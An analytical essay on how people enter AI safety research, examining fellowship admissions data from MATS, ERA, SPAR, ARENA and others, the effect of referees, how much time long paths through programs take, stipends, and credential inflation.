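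Only some fellowships ask for references. yeedrag had to provide two referees for MATS, Astra and ERA, but none for SPAR, LASR Labs or MARS, a mostly online research program similar to SPAR. Someone who knows nobody in the field can therefore get into SPAR, work with a mentor for three months and then name that mentor as a referee when applying to MATS.

In the summer 2026 round, MATS applicants could name up to two referees. References didn't count toward the composite score, as MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* explains, but the streams' reviewers read them in the third stage. Of the 2,203 applicants, 250 (11 percent) had a referee at an AI safety organization.

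For winter 2027, MATS planned to contact referees for only some of the applicants who reached the second stage. Referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing a letter. This should make applicants easier to compare, since every referee answers the same questions.

Astra's strategy and governance stream also requires at least two references. Constellation encourages applicants to include one from someone in its own network, whose judgment it is more likely to know. This helps applicants who have already worked with someone in that network, and an earlier fellowship is one of the main ways to do so.

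Referees from outside the field can be enough. yeedrag received offers from both Astra and ERA with two such referees. One was a manager at an insurance company, where yeedrag had spent a summer doing red-teaming research (deliberately trying to make a system fail), and the other was a professor who had supervised research in yeedrag's first year of university. This is only one case, and yeedrag wasn't a typical beginner, having a first-author paper and relevant research experience.

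Astra let applicants reuse their MATS references and coding-test score, but the two programs could still reach different decisions. One applicant, yeedrag, got full marks on the test and received an offer from Astra but not from MATS. When both programs accept the same person, the second acceptance is less informative because it is based partly on the same evidence.

### What rejection letters recommend

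Programs also influence what rejected applicants do next. The readiness grid's author gathered rejection letters from 20 organizations, mostly letters that the author and colleagues had received, and used an AI model to find common features. Almost half of the letters recommended BlueDot, more than any other organization. Nearly all encouraged the applicant to try again.

Recommending BlueDot makes sense for people who applied to a fellowship before learning the basics. But the author complained that people who have taken all of BlueDot's courses get the same advice, which leaves them feeling stuck at the start with no clear way forward. A commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds added that anyone who reaches a late stage is probably well past needing an introductory course.

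Some organizations tailor their letters more carefully. ML4Good has seven versions, including one that invites overqualified applicants to teach on its programs and one for people who narrowly missed a place. MATS varies its letters by how far the applicant got. One of the author's colleagues, who reached the third stage, received detailed comments on a work test, many of them written by a language model. Other organizations sent only a few generic sentences.

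Applicants can't tell from a standard letter that recommends BlueDot to everyone whether the lack of a course had anything to do with their rejection, and often it won't have. SPAR tells the people it rejects that mentors often have more strong applicants than places, and that many applicants already do most things right and just need to try again. Another introductory course would add a line to these applicants' CVs but wouldn't address the reason they were rejected.

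Returning applicants do seem to fare better than first-time applicants. In the summer 2026 round, MATS's streams ranked 15 percent of returning applicants and 6 percent of first-time applicants. But stronger applicants may be more likely to reapply, and the application form recorded only whether people had applied before. The difference therefore can't show whether those who took another course in the meantime benefited from it.

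## Whether earlier participation predicts selection and performance at MATS

MATS's 2026 analysis of its own admissions also contains the most direct public data on whether applicants who were already involved in AI safety do better. It compares applicants' backgrounds with whether a research stream ranked them in the summer 2026 round, and fellows' backgrounds with how mentors rated them in earlier cohorts. The rankings show what selectors favored, so only the mentor ratings are evidence of how good the fellows turned out to be. In several places MATS's written conclusions don't match its tables, which are more reliable.

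### Reading an AUC

MATS reports most of its results as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher on some measure than a randomly chosen unranked applicant, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect measure gives 1.0.

For example, suppose one ranked applicant has three kinds of earlier experience and another has one, while one unranked applicant has two kinds and another has one. Of the four possible pairs of a ranked and an unranked applicant, the ranked applicant has more kinds of experience in two, fewer in one, and the same number in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625.

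An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the number of places. Streams ranked 189 of the 2,203 applicants in summer 2026, so even a measure with a respectable AUC would give high scores to many applicants no stream ranked.

### Earlier involvement in AI safety

The measure closest to program participation is the number of kinds of AI safety engagement an applicant ticked on the form. MATS also tested how long applicants had been involved in the field and how closely their ranking of AI risks matched its reference order. The table gives each measure's AUC for predicting whether at least one stream ranked the applicant, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

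| Measure | All applicants | Empirical applicants at the third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of engagement ticked | 0.525 (0.501–0.547), n = 2,203 | 0.518 (0.494–0.542), n = 791 |
| Length of involvement | 0.597 (0.549–0.646), n = 1,235 | 0.573 (0.510–0.632), n = 470 |
| Match with MATS's ranking of AI risks | 0.646 (0.607–0.688), n = 2,199 | 0.612 (0.562–0.661), n = 791 |

The number of kinds of engagement predicts barely better than guessing. Length of involvement predicts somewhat better. MATS described its score as near 0.5 too, but at 0.597 it is closer to the risk-ranking test's score than to the count's. MATS could use only the answers it could convert into months or years, so the comparison probably left out people who wrote "none". If so, the result shows that longer involvement goes with a better chance than shorter involvement, but doesn't show how people with no involvement compare.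 Someone who has spent four years in the field has also had more time to publish and find collaborators, whether or not they took any programs.

The risk-ranking test was the best predictor of the three. Streams ranked 3.8 percent of applicants who scored in the lowest fifth and 15.1 percent of those who scored in the highest. MATS concluded that most of this effect came before the third stage, but about three-quarters of the test's advantage over guessing remained among third-stage applicants. A high score could reflect agreement with MATS's priorities rather than anything learned on a course.

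None of this shows whether ARENA or SPAR graduates do better than other applicants. The count is the number of categories an applicant ticked, so someone who took four BlueDot courses would tick "structured course" once, the same as someone who took one. MATS left the fields naming specific programs out of its analysis because of the form error. Those fields are reliable only for applicants who ticked both courses and research programs, but comparing courses with research programs depends most on applicants who did only one of them.

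Even with accurate records, a program that few applicants had taken would have a low AUC. Suppose streams ranked 20 of 100 SPAR graduates and 169 of the other 2,103 applicants, or 8 percent. SPAR graduates would be two and a half times as likely to be ranked, but the AUC for having done SPAR would be only 0.53, because most ranked applicants wouldn't have done it. A particular program could therefore be a strong credential even if engagement in general has a low AUC.

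In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, MATS also tested whether earlier engagement improved predictions when added to the composite score, which decided most places in the third stage. Adding the number of kinds of engagement lowered the AUC by 0.002, and adding length of involvement raised it by 0.014, both within the range of chance. But the composite already gives credit for relevant research, including research done at SPAR or another program, so the test could only detect an advantage from taking part beyond the research itself.

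MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives an AUC of 0.572 for the engagement count among the same 791 people, while the table above gives 0.518. MATS doesn't explain the difference, so the exact figures need some caution. The same analysis counted how many of five measures, including engagement, each applicant was above the median on. Streams ranked 9 percent of applicants who were above the median on none and 67 percent of the 24 who were above it on all five. The combined count had an AUC of 0.680, almost exactly the same as the composite alone.

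MATS identified only one group of applicants by where they had trained. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that the summer 2026 applicants included 23 people whom the mentor Neel Nanda had already trained. Streams ranked 13 of them, or 57 percent, compared with 19 percent of all empirical applicants at the third stage. The trainees' average composite score was slightly below that group's, so higher scores don't explain their success. But Nanda has his own selection process and may have ranked many of the 13 himself. If so, their success shows that a mentor likes to keep working with people he has trained, and is little evidence of how other mentors would view the same training.

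*My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a first-person account by an applicant who won a place in the OpenAI safety team's stream for autumn 2026 with no machine learning or AI safety experience on their résumé. This case shows that a missing credential doesn't rule an applicant out, but one case can't show how common such admissions are.

### Referees and returning applicants

Knowing someone in the field was associated with a much better chance of being ranked by a stream than having completed earlier programs was. MATS found that in summer 2026, streams ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization (49 of 250), compared with 7.2 percent of everyone else.

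Part of that gap comes from applicants who left the process early. "Everyone else" includes 412 people with no categorized referee, many of whom probably never named one, and streams ranked only three of them. Among applicants with at least one referee, streams ranked 19.6 percent of those with a referee at a safety organization and 8.9 percent of the rest, which is still more than double. The AUC for having a referee at a safety organization is only about 0.58 across all applicants, because about three-quarters of the people streams ranked had no such referee.

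The references may have helped directly, or these applicants may have been better and found work or mentors in the field for that reason. Having a referee at a safety organization also isn't proof that an applicant took part in an earlier program, since the referee could be an employer or a co-author.

Other referees made less difference. Streams ranked 11.3 percent of applicants with an academic referee in AI or machine learning and 12.2 percent of those with one in government or policy. MATS described government referees as a negative sign, but in its table applicants with one were ranked more often than those without. Only applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI were less likely to be ranked than those without one, at 4.4 percent.

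Returning applicants, who may or may not have taken a program since they last applied, had a similar advantage. MATS concluded that this advantage came mostly from the earlier stages and narrowed substantially at the third stage. This is true of the ratio but not of the gap in percentage points.

| Group | Returning applicants ranked | First-time applicants ranked | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
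| All applicants | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) | 2.4 | 8.9 points |
| Empirical applicants at the third stage | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) | 1.8 | 11.3 points |

Returning applicants' advantage seems to have come about equally from the earlier stages and the last one. They were 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to be in the third-stage empirical group, and once there they were 1.8 times as likely to be ranked. The composite doesn't explain the second advantage, since the two groups' averages at that stage were close (2.51 and 2.44). Reviewers must have preferred something the composite missed, perhaps a better sense of which streams to apply to or an existing acquaintance with a mentor.

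### How mentors rated the fellows

A credential could impress selectors without predicting good work, so MATS checked credentials against mentors' ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts (MATS 7.0 to 9.0). Mentors scored each fellow from roughly 1 to 10 on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averaged the four scores. Mentors had not yet rated the summer 2026 fellows when MATS wrote the analysis.

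These ratings are a rough measure of performance. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall factor accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the four scores, so a fellow whom a mentor thinks well of tends to score well on all of them. Mentors had also often picked the fellows they later rated. Their ratings were only weakly related to the grades that other reviewers gave the research plans fellows wrote during the program. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

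MATS compared the ratings with only one credential-like feature, the type of referee, and could do so for only one cohort, 9.0. The table shows those ratings, from MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, beside the summer 2026 selection results.

| Referee's field | Applicants ranked, with / without such a referee (10.0) | Average mentor rating, with / without (9.0) | Fellows with such a referee (9.0) |
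|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 19.6% / 7.2% | 7.65 / 7.31 | 32 of 86 |
| Academic AI or machine learning | 11.3% / 7.1% | 7.18 / 7.67 | 40 of 86 |
| AI industry | 10.2% / 8.3% | 7.19 / 7.52 | 21 of 86 |

Fellows with a referee at a safety organization got ratings only about a third of a point higher than the other 54. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the middle half of ratings in that cohort ran from 6.75 to 8.25. With that spread and groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in nearly one comparison in five.

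MATS then tested whether knowing about the referee helped predict fellows' ratings beyond its central reviewers' application scores. Among the 59 fellows with complete data, the scores explained 18.3 percent of the variation in ratings, and adding the referee did not change that figure. MATS suggested that the scores already reflected whatever could be learned from the referee, since the reviewers had assessed motivation to work on AI safety, among other things. With 59 people, though, the difference in ratings may also have been due to chance.

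Applications as a whole didn't predict mentors' ratings very well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that application features explained 8 percent of the variation in ratings in the first cohort, 34 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third. (MATS summarized this as under 25 percent in every cohort, which is true only of the first.) Some of the explained variation is due to chance, because a formula with several features will always fit a small group to some extent. Features unrelated to the ratings would on average explain 5 to 9 percent in the first cohort, which had 57 fellows, and 11 to 17 percent in the other two, depending on how MATS coded the features. The first cohort's result is therefore no better than chance. The features for the later two cohorts also included central reviewers' scores, which may be why they explained more.

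None of the features MATS used in the three cohorts recorded whether applicants had taken part in earlier programs. MATS used coding scores, education, graded items from applicants' backgrounds and, in the later cohorts, reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The low figures show that it is hard to predict from an application who will impress a mentor, but MATS never tested whether a place at ARENA or SPAR predicts it.

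MATS also tried to predict which fellows would publish after the program, in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*. The AUCs were higher, at 0.72 to 0.78, and in the two latest cohorts the strongest feature was the reviewers' score for an applicant's existing publications. But MATS tested each formula on the same fellows it had used to fit it, as few as 21 in one cohort, so these AUCs are probably too high. The features again didn't include participation in earlier programs.

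MATS's coding test predicted selection better than it predicted performance. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that the test predicted admission fairly well in all three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. Fellows with higher coding scores also tended to get lower ratings for mission alignment, though this was weak in the last cohort. MATS took the results as significant evidence against scoring applicants on the test, but it still uses a coding test for winter 2027.

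### Range restriction

MATS has ratings only for people it admitted, and this can hide a real relationship between earlier participation and performance. Suppose 180 people apply, and half have completed an earlier program. Of the 90 graduates, 40 are strong, 30 are average and 20 are weak. Of the 90 others, 20 are strong, 30 are average and 40 are weak. The program is a useful credential in this pool, since graduates are twice as likely as the others to be strong.

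Now suppose the selectors admit every strong applicant and no weak ones. Among average applicants they favor the credential, admitting everyone who completed the program but only half of those who didn't. The fellowship then has 70 program graduates, 40 of them strong, and 35 other fellows, 20 of them strong. Both groups are 57 percent strong, so anyone who studied only the fellows would conclude that the credential had no predictive value.

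If the selectors rely on the credential more heavily and turn away every average applicant without it, the relationship reverses.

| | Strong, with earlier program | Strong, without it |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 of 90 (44%) | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Admitted, if selectors take half of the average applicants without the program | 40 of 70 (57%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| Admitted, if they take none of them | 40 of 70 (57%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |

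People without the credential had to be better in other ways to get into MATS. This is an example of range restriction, in which a measure looks less informative because everyone studied was already selected using it or something related. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes the same effect at an imaginary university that admits people for academic or sporting ability. Its students appear to be good at one or the other, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants.

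MATS's referee results resemble the last row. Applicants with academic or AI industry referees were more likely to be ranked than those without, but fellows with such referees got lower ratings than other fellows. The selection and rating figures come from different cohorts, and the rating differences are small enough that chance could explain much of the pattern.

Range restriction probably also affects the results for the composite score. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the composite has an AUC of 0.823 among all 1,683 empirical applicants but 0.678 among the 791 at the third stage. The higher figure is inflated because MATS used the composite itself to decide who reached the streams, and the lower one leaves out most of the weak applicants, so the composite's true predictive value is hard to judge from either.

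The problem is worse in the one comparison with an outside test. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that gave applicants a five-hour engineering task, which the two companies had designed without reference to MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and task scores among the 87 people who finished the task. The confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.26, and MATS noted that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

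Researchers have had the same argument about the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools have used in admissions. Bridgeman and Cline (2022), in *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?*, objected that studies finding no link between scores and success came from selective PhD programs with hardly any low-scoring students, so they couldn't show how low scorers would have done. Bridgeman worked for the company that makes the test, but the objection holds regardless. They also showed that a weak correlation can matter in practice. Among 315 chemistry students, the correlation between quantitative scores and dropping out was only −0.18, but 30 percent of the lowest-scoring quarter dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the highest.

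*Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (Weissman, 2019) criticizes a study of physics students for range restriction too, and for treating a failure to find an effect as proof that there is none. The second criticism applies to MATS's comparison of referees, because 59 fellows are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Range restriction doesn't explain every null result, however. In *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) studied 4,659 graduates of programs that train doctors as researchers. Neither grades nor admission test scores predicted who went on to a research career, even between the top and bottom fifths. The graduates' college grades ranged from 2.09 to 4.00, so their records weren't nearly identical. Like MATS's fellows, though, they had all been good enough in some respect to get in.

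The coding test result is harder to dismiss than the referee result because it comes from three MATS cohorts. Across the 198 fellows, the correlation between coding scores and performance was about −0.09, and the margin of error allows for only a very weak positive relationship. Admitting only people with high coding scores would shrink a positive correlation but wouldn't normally remove it. If the test predicts performance among applicants but not among fellows, MATS must have admitted weaker coders who made up for it with other strengths that mentors value. It may well have done so, since streams in those cohorts reviewed applications themselves and could weigh coding against everything else.

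The importance of a null result therefore depends on who is using it. An employer choosing between two MATS fellows is choosing from a group much like the one MATS studied, and has little reason to prefer the fellow with the higher coding score if mentors' ratings are a fair guide to the job. MATS has to choose among more than 2,000 applicants, most of whom it will never see at work. The ratings of 50 to 70 fellows per cohort are weak evidence against using a coding test to select applicants, and no evidence against considering whether they completed an earlier program.

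## How many programs people take and how long entry takes

Most people in late-stage fellowships seem to have done only one. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows at nine programs. The programs included MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, the Talos Network, which prepares people for jobs in European AI policy, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5 percent) had done at least one other AI safety fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one afterwards, so about 13 seem to have done both.

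The table shows the six programs with more than 50 profiles.

| Program | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS than after it, while ERA fellows were more likely to do one after. ERA alumni were about three times as likely as MATS alumni to go on to another fellowship, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The difference between before and after ERA is less certain. Eight people had done a fellowship before ERA and 17 did one after, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine if both orders were equally likely.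 Clay suggested ERA may be an earlier-stage program than its reputation implies. This gives some support to the readiness grid, which placed ERA a stage below MATS.

MATS's figure may also be low because most of its fellows get an extension, which Clay presumably counted as part of the same fellowship. At ERA only the top fellows get one, so others who want more research time have to find it elsewhere.

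The strongest links on the technical side were between MATS and SPAR (13), AI Safety Camp (9) and ARENA (7). In governance, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, 9 with IAPS and 7 with Talos. These numbers combine moves in both directions. GovAI's four largest links add up to 33, but only 24 of its alumni had done another fellowship, so either several people did three or more programs or Clay counted some links twice. The links are more reliable for identifying which programs share people than for estimating how many.

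SPAR and ARENA appear among the links, so Clay's "other fellowships" apparently include part-time programs and bootcamps. Probably fewer than 21.5 percent of people, therefore, did two late-stage fellowships.

Other limits of the data make the figures too low. Clay could count only what people put on LinkedIn, and thought fellows were much less likely to list less competitive programs. Some of the 647 were still in their fellowship and hadn't had a chance to do another. Many alumni are also missing. Clay found 218 MATS profiles, while MATS had supported more than 500 researchers by January 2026. Clay also left out Astra, LASR Labs and Anthropic's fellowship, and called the choice of programs somewhat arbitrary.

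### Whether a second fellowship is a waste

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another fellowship, since each of the nine programs should be able to lead directly to a job. A commenter disagreed, arguing that if a fellowship is a mixture of mentorship and funding for a career change, some people will need about three months of it and others about six, and a second fellowship is one way to get six months.

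MATS's experience supports the commenter. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues reported in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that at the end of that program, more than 60 percent of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Three months is a short time to start and publish a project in a new field. MATS also gives most of its fellows at least six more months, so if extra time were wasteful in itself, these extensions would be a much bigger waste than the 72 repeat fellowships in Clay's data.

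Unlike an extension, a second fellowship requires the fellow to apply again, wait for the next cohort and get to know another mentor. It also takes a place that a newcomer could have had. Clay's data can't show how often a second fellowship was worthwhile, because LinkedIn profiles don't record whether people wanted more training or couldn't find a job.

### How many participants come from earlier programs

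Programs rarely publish the share of their participants who had already done another AI safety program. MATS can't report it for summer 2026 because of the error in its application form. LASR Labs and Talos have published no retrospective or impact report, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*. The nearest figure for BlueDot is an old one about prior work rather than prior programs. *2022 AI Alignment Course* found that 5 percent of participants were working on AI safety before they took the course.

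ARENA's figures come closest to showing how many participants had already completed another program. In its eighth round, in May and June 2026, 8 of 26 participants (31 percent) came from AI safety work or fellowships. This group included independent researchers as well as people who had recently finished another program, so the share with an earlier program could be lower. It could also be higher, because ARENA recorded each participant's main occupation, and a doctoral student who had done SPAR would probably count as a doctoral student.

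Six of the 26 participants had lined up full-time AI safety jobs before ARENA started, and they used the bootcamp to prepare for that work.

Fellows' public biographies give another estimate. The table covers ERA's two 2026 cohorts, listed on its summer page and in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows*, and one IAPS cohort, listed in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. A biography counts if it mentions taking part in an AI safety course, bootcamp, part-time research program or fellowship, even one that was still running. Jobs, internships, teaching and organizing student groups don't count. The last column includes only competitive fellowships similar to the nine Clay studied.

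| Cohort | Biographies | Any other program | A competitive fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, winter 2026 | 26 | 5 (19%) | 1 (4%) |
| ERA, summer 2026 | 24 | 7 (29%) | 4 (17%) |
| IAPS, 2026 | 28 | 6 (21%) | 5 (18%) |
| Total | 78 | 18 (23%) | 10 (13%) |

About a quarter of the 78 fellows mention another program, and only a few mention more than one. None lists the full sequence of an introductory course, a bootcamp, a part-time project and an earlier fellowship. The ten senior fellows at IAPS mostly have long careers in government or the military, and two of them had done a competitive fellowship before.

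These are minimum figures, since a hundred-word biography leaves a lot out. Only one of the 78 mentions taking part in BlueDot and no other program, which is surprisingly few given how many people have taken its courses, so the true share who had taken an introductory course is probably much higher. The figures for competitive fellowships should be more accurate, because people have good reason to mention those.

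### A short path and a long path

Program dates from 2025 and 2026 show how much time a longer path can take. Suppose two people joined MATS's autumn 2026 cohort, and each got into every program they applied to on the first attempt. One learned the basics alone and applied directly to MATS, while the other first took a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then SPAR.

According to MATS, the direct applicant had to apply by June 7, 2026, and the fellowship ran from September 28 to December 4. That is a 16-week wait and 10 weeks in the program, or about six months in total.

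The other person could have started a six-week BlueDot course in early September 2025 and finished by October 18, when applications closed for ARENA's January round. SPAR applications closed on January 14, during ARENA. The table lists the weeks spent waiting for each program separately from the weeks spent in it. It assumes a six-month MATS extension, which starts about two weeks after the main program ends.

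| Program | Dates | Weeks waiting | Weeks in program |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot course, part-time | September 6 to October 18, 2025 | 0 | 6 |
| ARENA, full-time | January 5 to February 6, 2026 | 11 | 5 |
| SPAR, part-time | February 16 to May 16, 2026 | 1 | 13 |
| MATS, full-time | September 28 to December 4, 2026 | 19 | 10 |
| Subtotal | | 31 | 34 |
| MATS extension, full-time | December 2026 to June 2027 | 2 | 26 |
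| Total | | 33 | 60 |

The longer path takes 65 weeks to reach the end of MATS, compared with 26 for the direct one. Of the extra 39 weeks, 24 are in programs and 15 are spent waiting. With the extension, the longer path takes 93 weeks, or about 21 months, and the direct path takes 54 weeks. A 12-month extension would bring the longer path to over two years.

The comparison makes the direct path look somewhat shorter than it is, because it leaves out the time the direct applicant spent learning alone. Participants in ARENA's eighth round estimated they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material by themselves, so someone who needs those skills doesn't save five weeks by skipping ARENA.

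People can keep a job or continue a degree while they wait between programs, and also during the BlueDot course and SPAR. ARENA, which lasts five weeks, is the only full-time commitment on the longer path to MATS.

The wait between the application deadline and the start date varies a lot between programs. Applications for the 12-week MATS program starting in January 2027 closed on September 6, 2026, 19 weeks ahead. Applications for GovAI's 12-week summer 2027 fellowship close on November 22, 2026, 28 weeks before it starts on June 7. A wait that long suits students planning a summer, but not someone who has just lost a job.

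Rejections can add more time than any of these programs. Of the applicants MATS streams ranked in summer 2026, 46 percent had applied before, and most of them had presumably been rejected at least once. An applicant with a one in three chance in each round would need three rounds on average, which adds a year of waiting if cohorts start every six months. In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three, which would cut that extra wait to eight months and could save repeat applicants more time than skipping a bootcamp.

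### Extensions

Most MATS fellows stay much longer than the advertised 10 or 12 weeks. About 75 percent continue into an extension, and MATS estimated that extensions account for around 60 percent of all the time people spend as fellows. These figures are consistent with most extensions lasting six months. If three-quarters of fellows stay another 26 weeks after the first 12, extensions add an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow, and the average fellow spends about seven months at MATS.

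For autumn 2026, MATS put the share receiving an extension at over 80 percent. Its *Summer 2025* page gives roughly 80 percent, but as the share of those who apply. If 80 percent of applicants succeed and 75 percent of all fellows continue, about 94 percent of fellows must be applying. Very few seem to have a job they would prefer when the main program ends.

MATS decides which fellows may continue based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work from the main program. Fellows work much more independently during the extension. Other fellowships offer shorter extensions, such as Pivotal's biodefense fellowship, which extends strong projects by up to two months.

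Whether an extension lengthens the path to a first job depends partly on what counts as a job. An extension at MATS pays $7,680 a month, or about $46,000 over six months, for full-time research. This is much like a short research contract, and many academics start their careers with something similar. But it ends on a fixed date, and the fellow still has to find an employer afterwards. Rocket and colleagues found that fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort came to see most obstacles to their careers as smaller during the program, but they came to see funding as a bigger obstacle, which an extension only postpones.

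### Whether the path is getting longer

No published data show that people now typically take longer to get their first job in AI safety. To find out, someone would have to record when people started their first program and when they got their first job, then compare people who started in different years. Clay's profiles might make this possible, but the published figures combine all years.

The closest available comparison is for ERA fellows. In Clay's data, 9.5 percent of them had done another fellowship first. In the two ERA cohorts from 2026, 24 percent of biographies mention another program, and 10 percent mention a competitive fellowship. The share has more than doubled if Clay counted programs such as SPAR and ARENA, as the list of links suggests, but has barely changed if Clay counted only competitive fellowships. People may also be more willing to mention a small program in an ERA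 biography than on LinkedIn.

ARENA's figures have the same problem. In January 2026, ARENA counted 3 AI safety researchers among 29 participants, and in the next round 8 of 26 came from AI safety work or fellowships. The second category is broader, and the cohorts are only a few months apart.

Some programs have become shorter, while the wait for ARENA has nearly doubled. BlueDot has shortened its introductory courses. The alignment course described in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) ran from June to October, while people can now finish some BlueDot courses in a week. MATS's autumn cohort was two weeks shorter than its summer one. In 2024, ARENA started about six weeks after its application deadline, and several participants said this was too little notice to arrange five weeks away from work. ARENA decided to plan further ahead, and the gap was 11 weeks in both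 2026 rounds described above. The longer gap delays entry but makes it easier for people with jobs to attend.

Longer paths are available. A newcomer can now take BlueDot's eight-week residential fellowship after an introductory course, and an experienced researcher can spend up to two years in MATS's Residency. But MATS extensions already existed in the winter of 2023-24. New programs lengthen the path only if people take them in addition to the old ones, and most fellows' profiles and biographies mention no other program.

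But profiles of fellows could miss the people for whom entry has slowed the most. Someone who has finished two courses and a SPAR project and is still applying for a first fellowship doesn't appear in Clay's data or on ERA's website. If entry were getting slower, the first sign might be a growing number of such people, but nobody seems to be counting them.

### What a long path costs

In the example above, the person on the longer path does roughly 290 to 500 hours of unpaid work before reaching MATS. The BlueDot course takes 25 to 40 hours, ARENA takes about 200 (at 40 hours a week), and SPAR takes 65 to 260. Applications take additional time. One person who applied to seven programs for 2025 and 2026 recorded about 61 hours of forms, tests and interviews. They got three offers, so a less successful applicant might spend much longer.

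Interviews in 2026 with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, or had recently entered it, suggest that such totals are common. Most described spending hundreds of hours on courses, applications, fellowships, conferences and mentoring, often alongside a full-time job. At least three had left stable, well-paid positions while supporting a family. Seven no longer felt that continuing was sustainable. Five had focused on their own projects, such as consultancies, instead of waiting for an organization to take them on.

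Seven of 18 is an unreliable estimate of how many people reach that point. Most of the interviewees had come forward after reading an earlier article on problems in AI safety hiring, so frustrated people were probably more likely to take part. The interviews also included both people who had found work and people still looking, and some of the strain came from long hiring processes for jobs. The interviews are better evidence of the burdens people face than of how often they give up.

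The unpaid programs are easiest for people with savings, a partner's income or a flexible schedule. A student can fit SPAR around a degree. Someone who spends 20 hours a week on SPAR alongside a full-time job will work about 60 hours a week for three months, which is hardly possible with young children. Even with expenses covered, an employee who takes five weeks of unpaid leave for ARENA loses about a tenth of a year's salary and may still have rent or a mortgage to pay at home.

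Some people can't attend a program even when it covers their expenses. ARENA selected 69 people in its two most recent reported rounds, and 17 of them, about a quarter, were unable to attend because of personal circumstances. ARENA doesn't say what the circumstances were, and some of these people may have had better offers. It admitted four people to the January round who had impressed it in earlier rounds but couldn't come then.

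Before winter 2023-24, MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. Rocket and colleagues reported that 35 percent would have come without a stipend, and that the rest would have needed about $3,500 a month on average. Those willing to accept little mentioned savings, other funding, jobs to go back to, and the free housing and food. The survey couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low, though Rocket and colleagues had heard of one such person.

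Higher stipends can also mean fewer places. After the survey, MATS and the charity that paid the stipends cut them from $40 to $30 an hour ($4,800 a month). This freed enough money for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. Stipends have since risen to $5,000 a month for autumn 2026 and $6,400 for winter 2027. Fellowships in London can pay much less. Pivotal offered £6,000 for nine weeks in 2026, or £8,000 for senior fellows, plus £2,000 towards housing for people who had to move.

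On the longer path, a generous stipend at the end doesn't cover living costs during the earlier stages. The person in the example starts the BlueDot course in September 2025 and gets their first stipend, from MATS, more than a year later. The direct applicant can keep a job until the fellowship begins. People who can't afford unpaid work therefore have the most to gain from applying directly, but they may also have had the least time to build the research experience that selectors want.

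Career transition grants could fill this gap, since they pay people to study or do research outside a program. Three of the 18 professionals had won such a grant or a paid fellowship. One who had made the move successfully thought the grants were a good idea but found them opaque and hard to navigate from outside the field. Applying also takes time, and the people who most need the money often have the fewest contacts who could explain how to get it.

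## Whether programs now demand more for the same place

A longer path into AI safety may be justified if the work has become harder and people need the extra training. But people may also be taking more programs only because their competitors do. The sociologist Randall Collins described this problem in *The Credential Society* (1979), arguing that American employers kept asking for more education even though most jobs had changed little. In a 1971 article, Collins cited an estimate that about 15 percent of the rise in American workers' education during the twentieth century came from a shift toward more skilled occupations, and the rest came from better-educated people doing the same kinds of jobs.

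The economist Fred Hirsch explained in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) why people go along with rising demands for the same place. Some goods are positional, meaning their value to one person depends on how few others have them. Hirsch compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Credentials for a fellowship work partly like this. If MATS has 120 places and every applicant takes ARENA first, the same number of people get in, and each has spent five more weeks preparing, though they have also learned something they can use afterwards.

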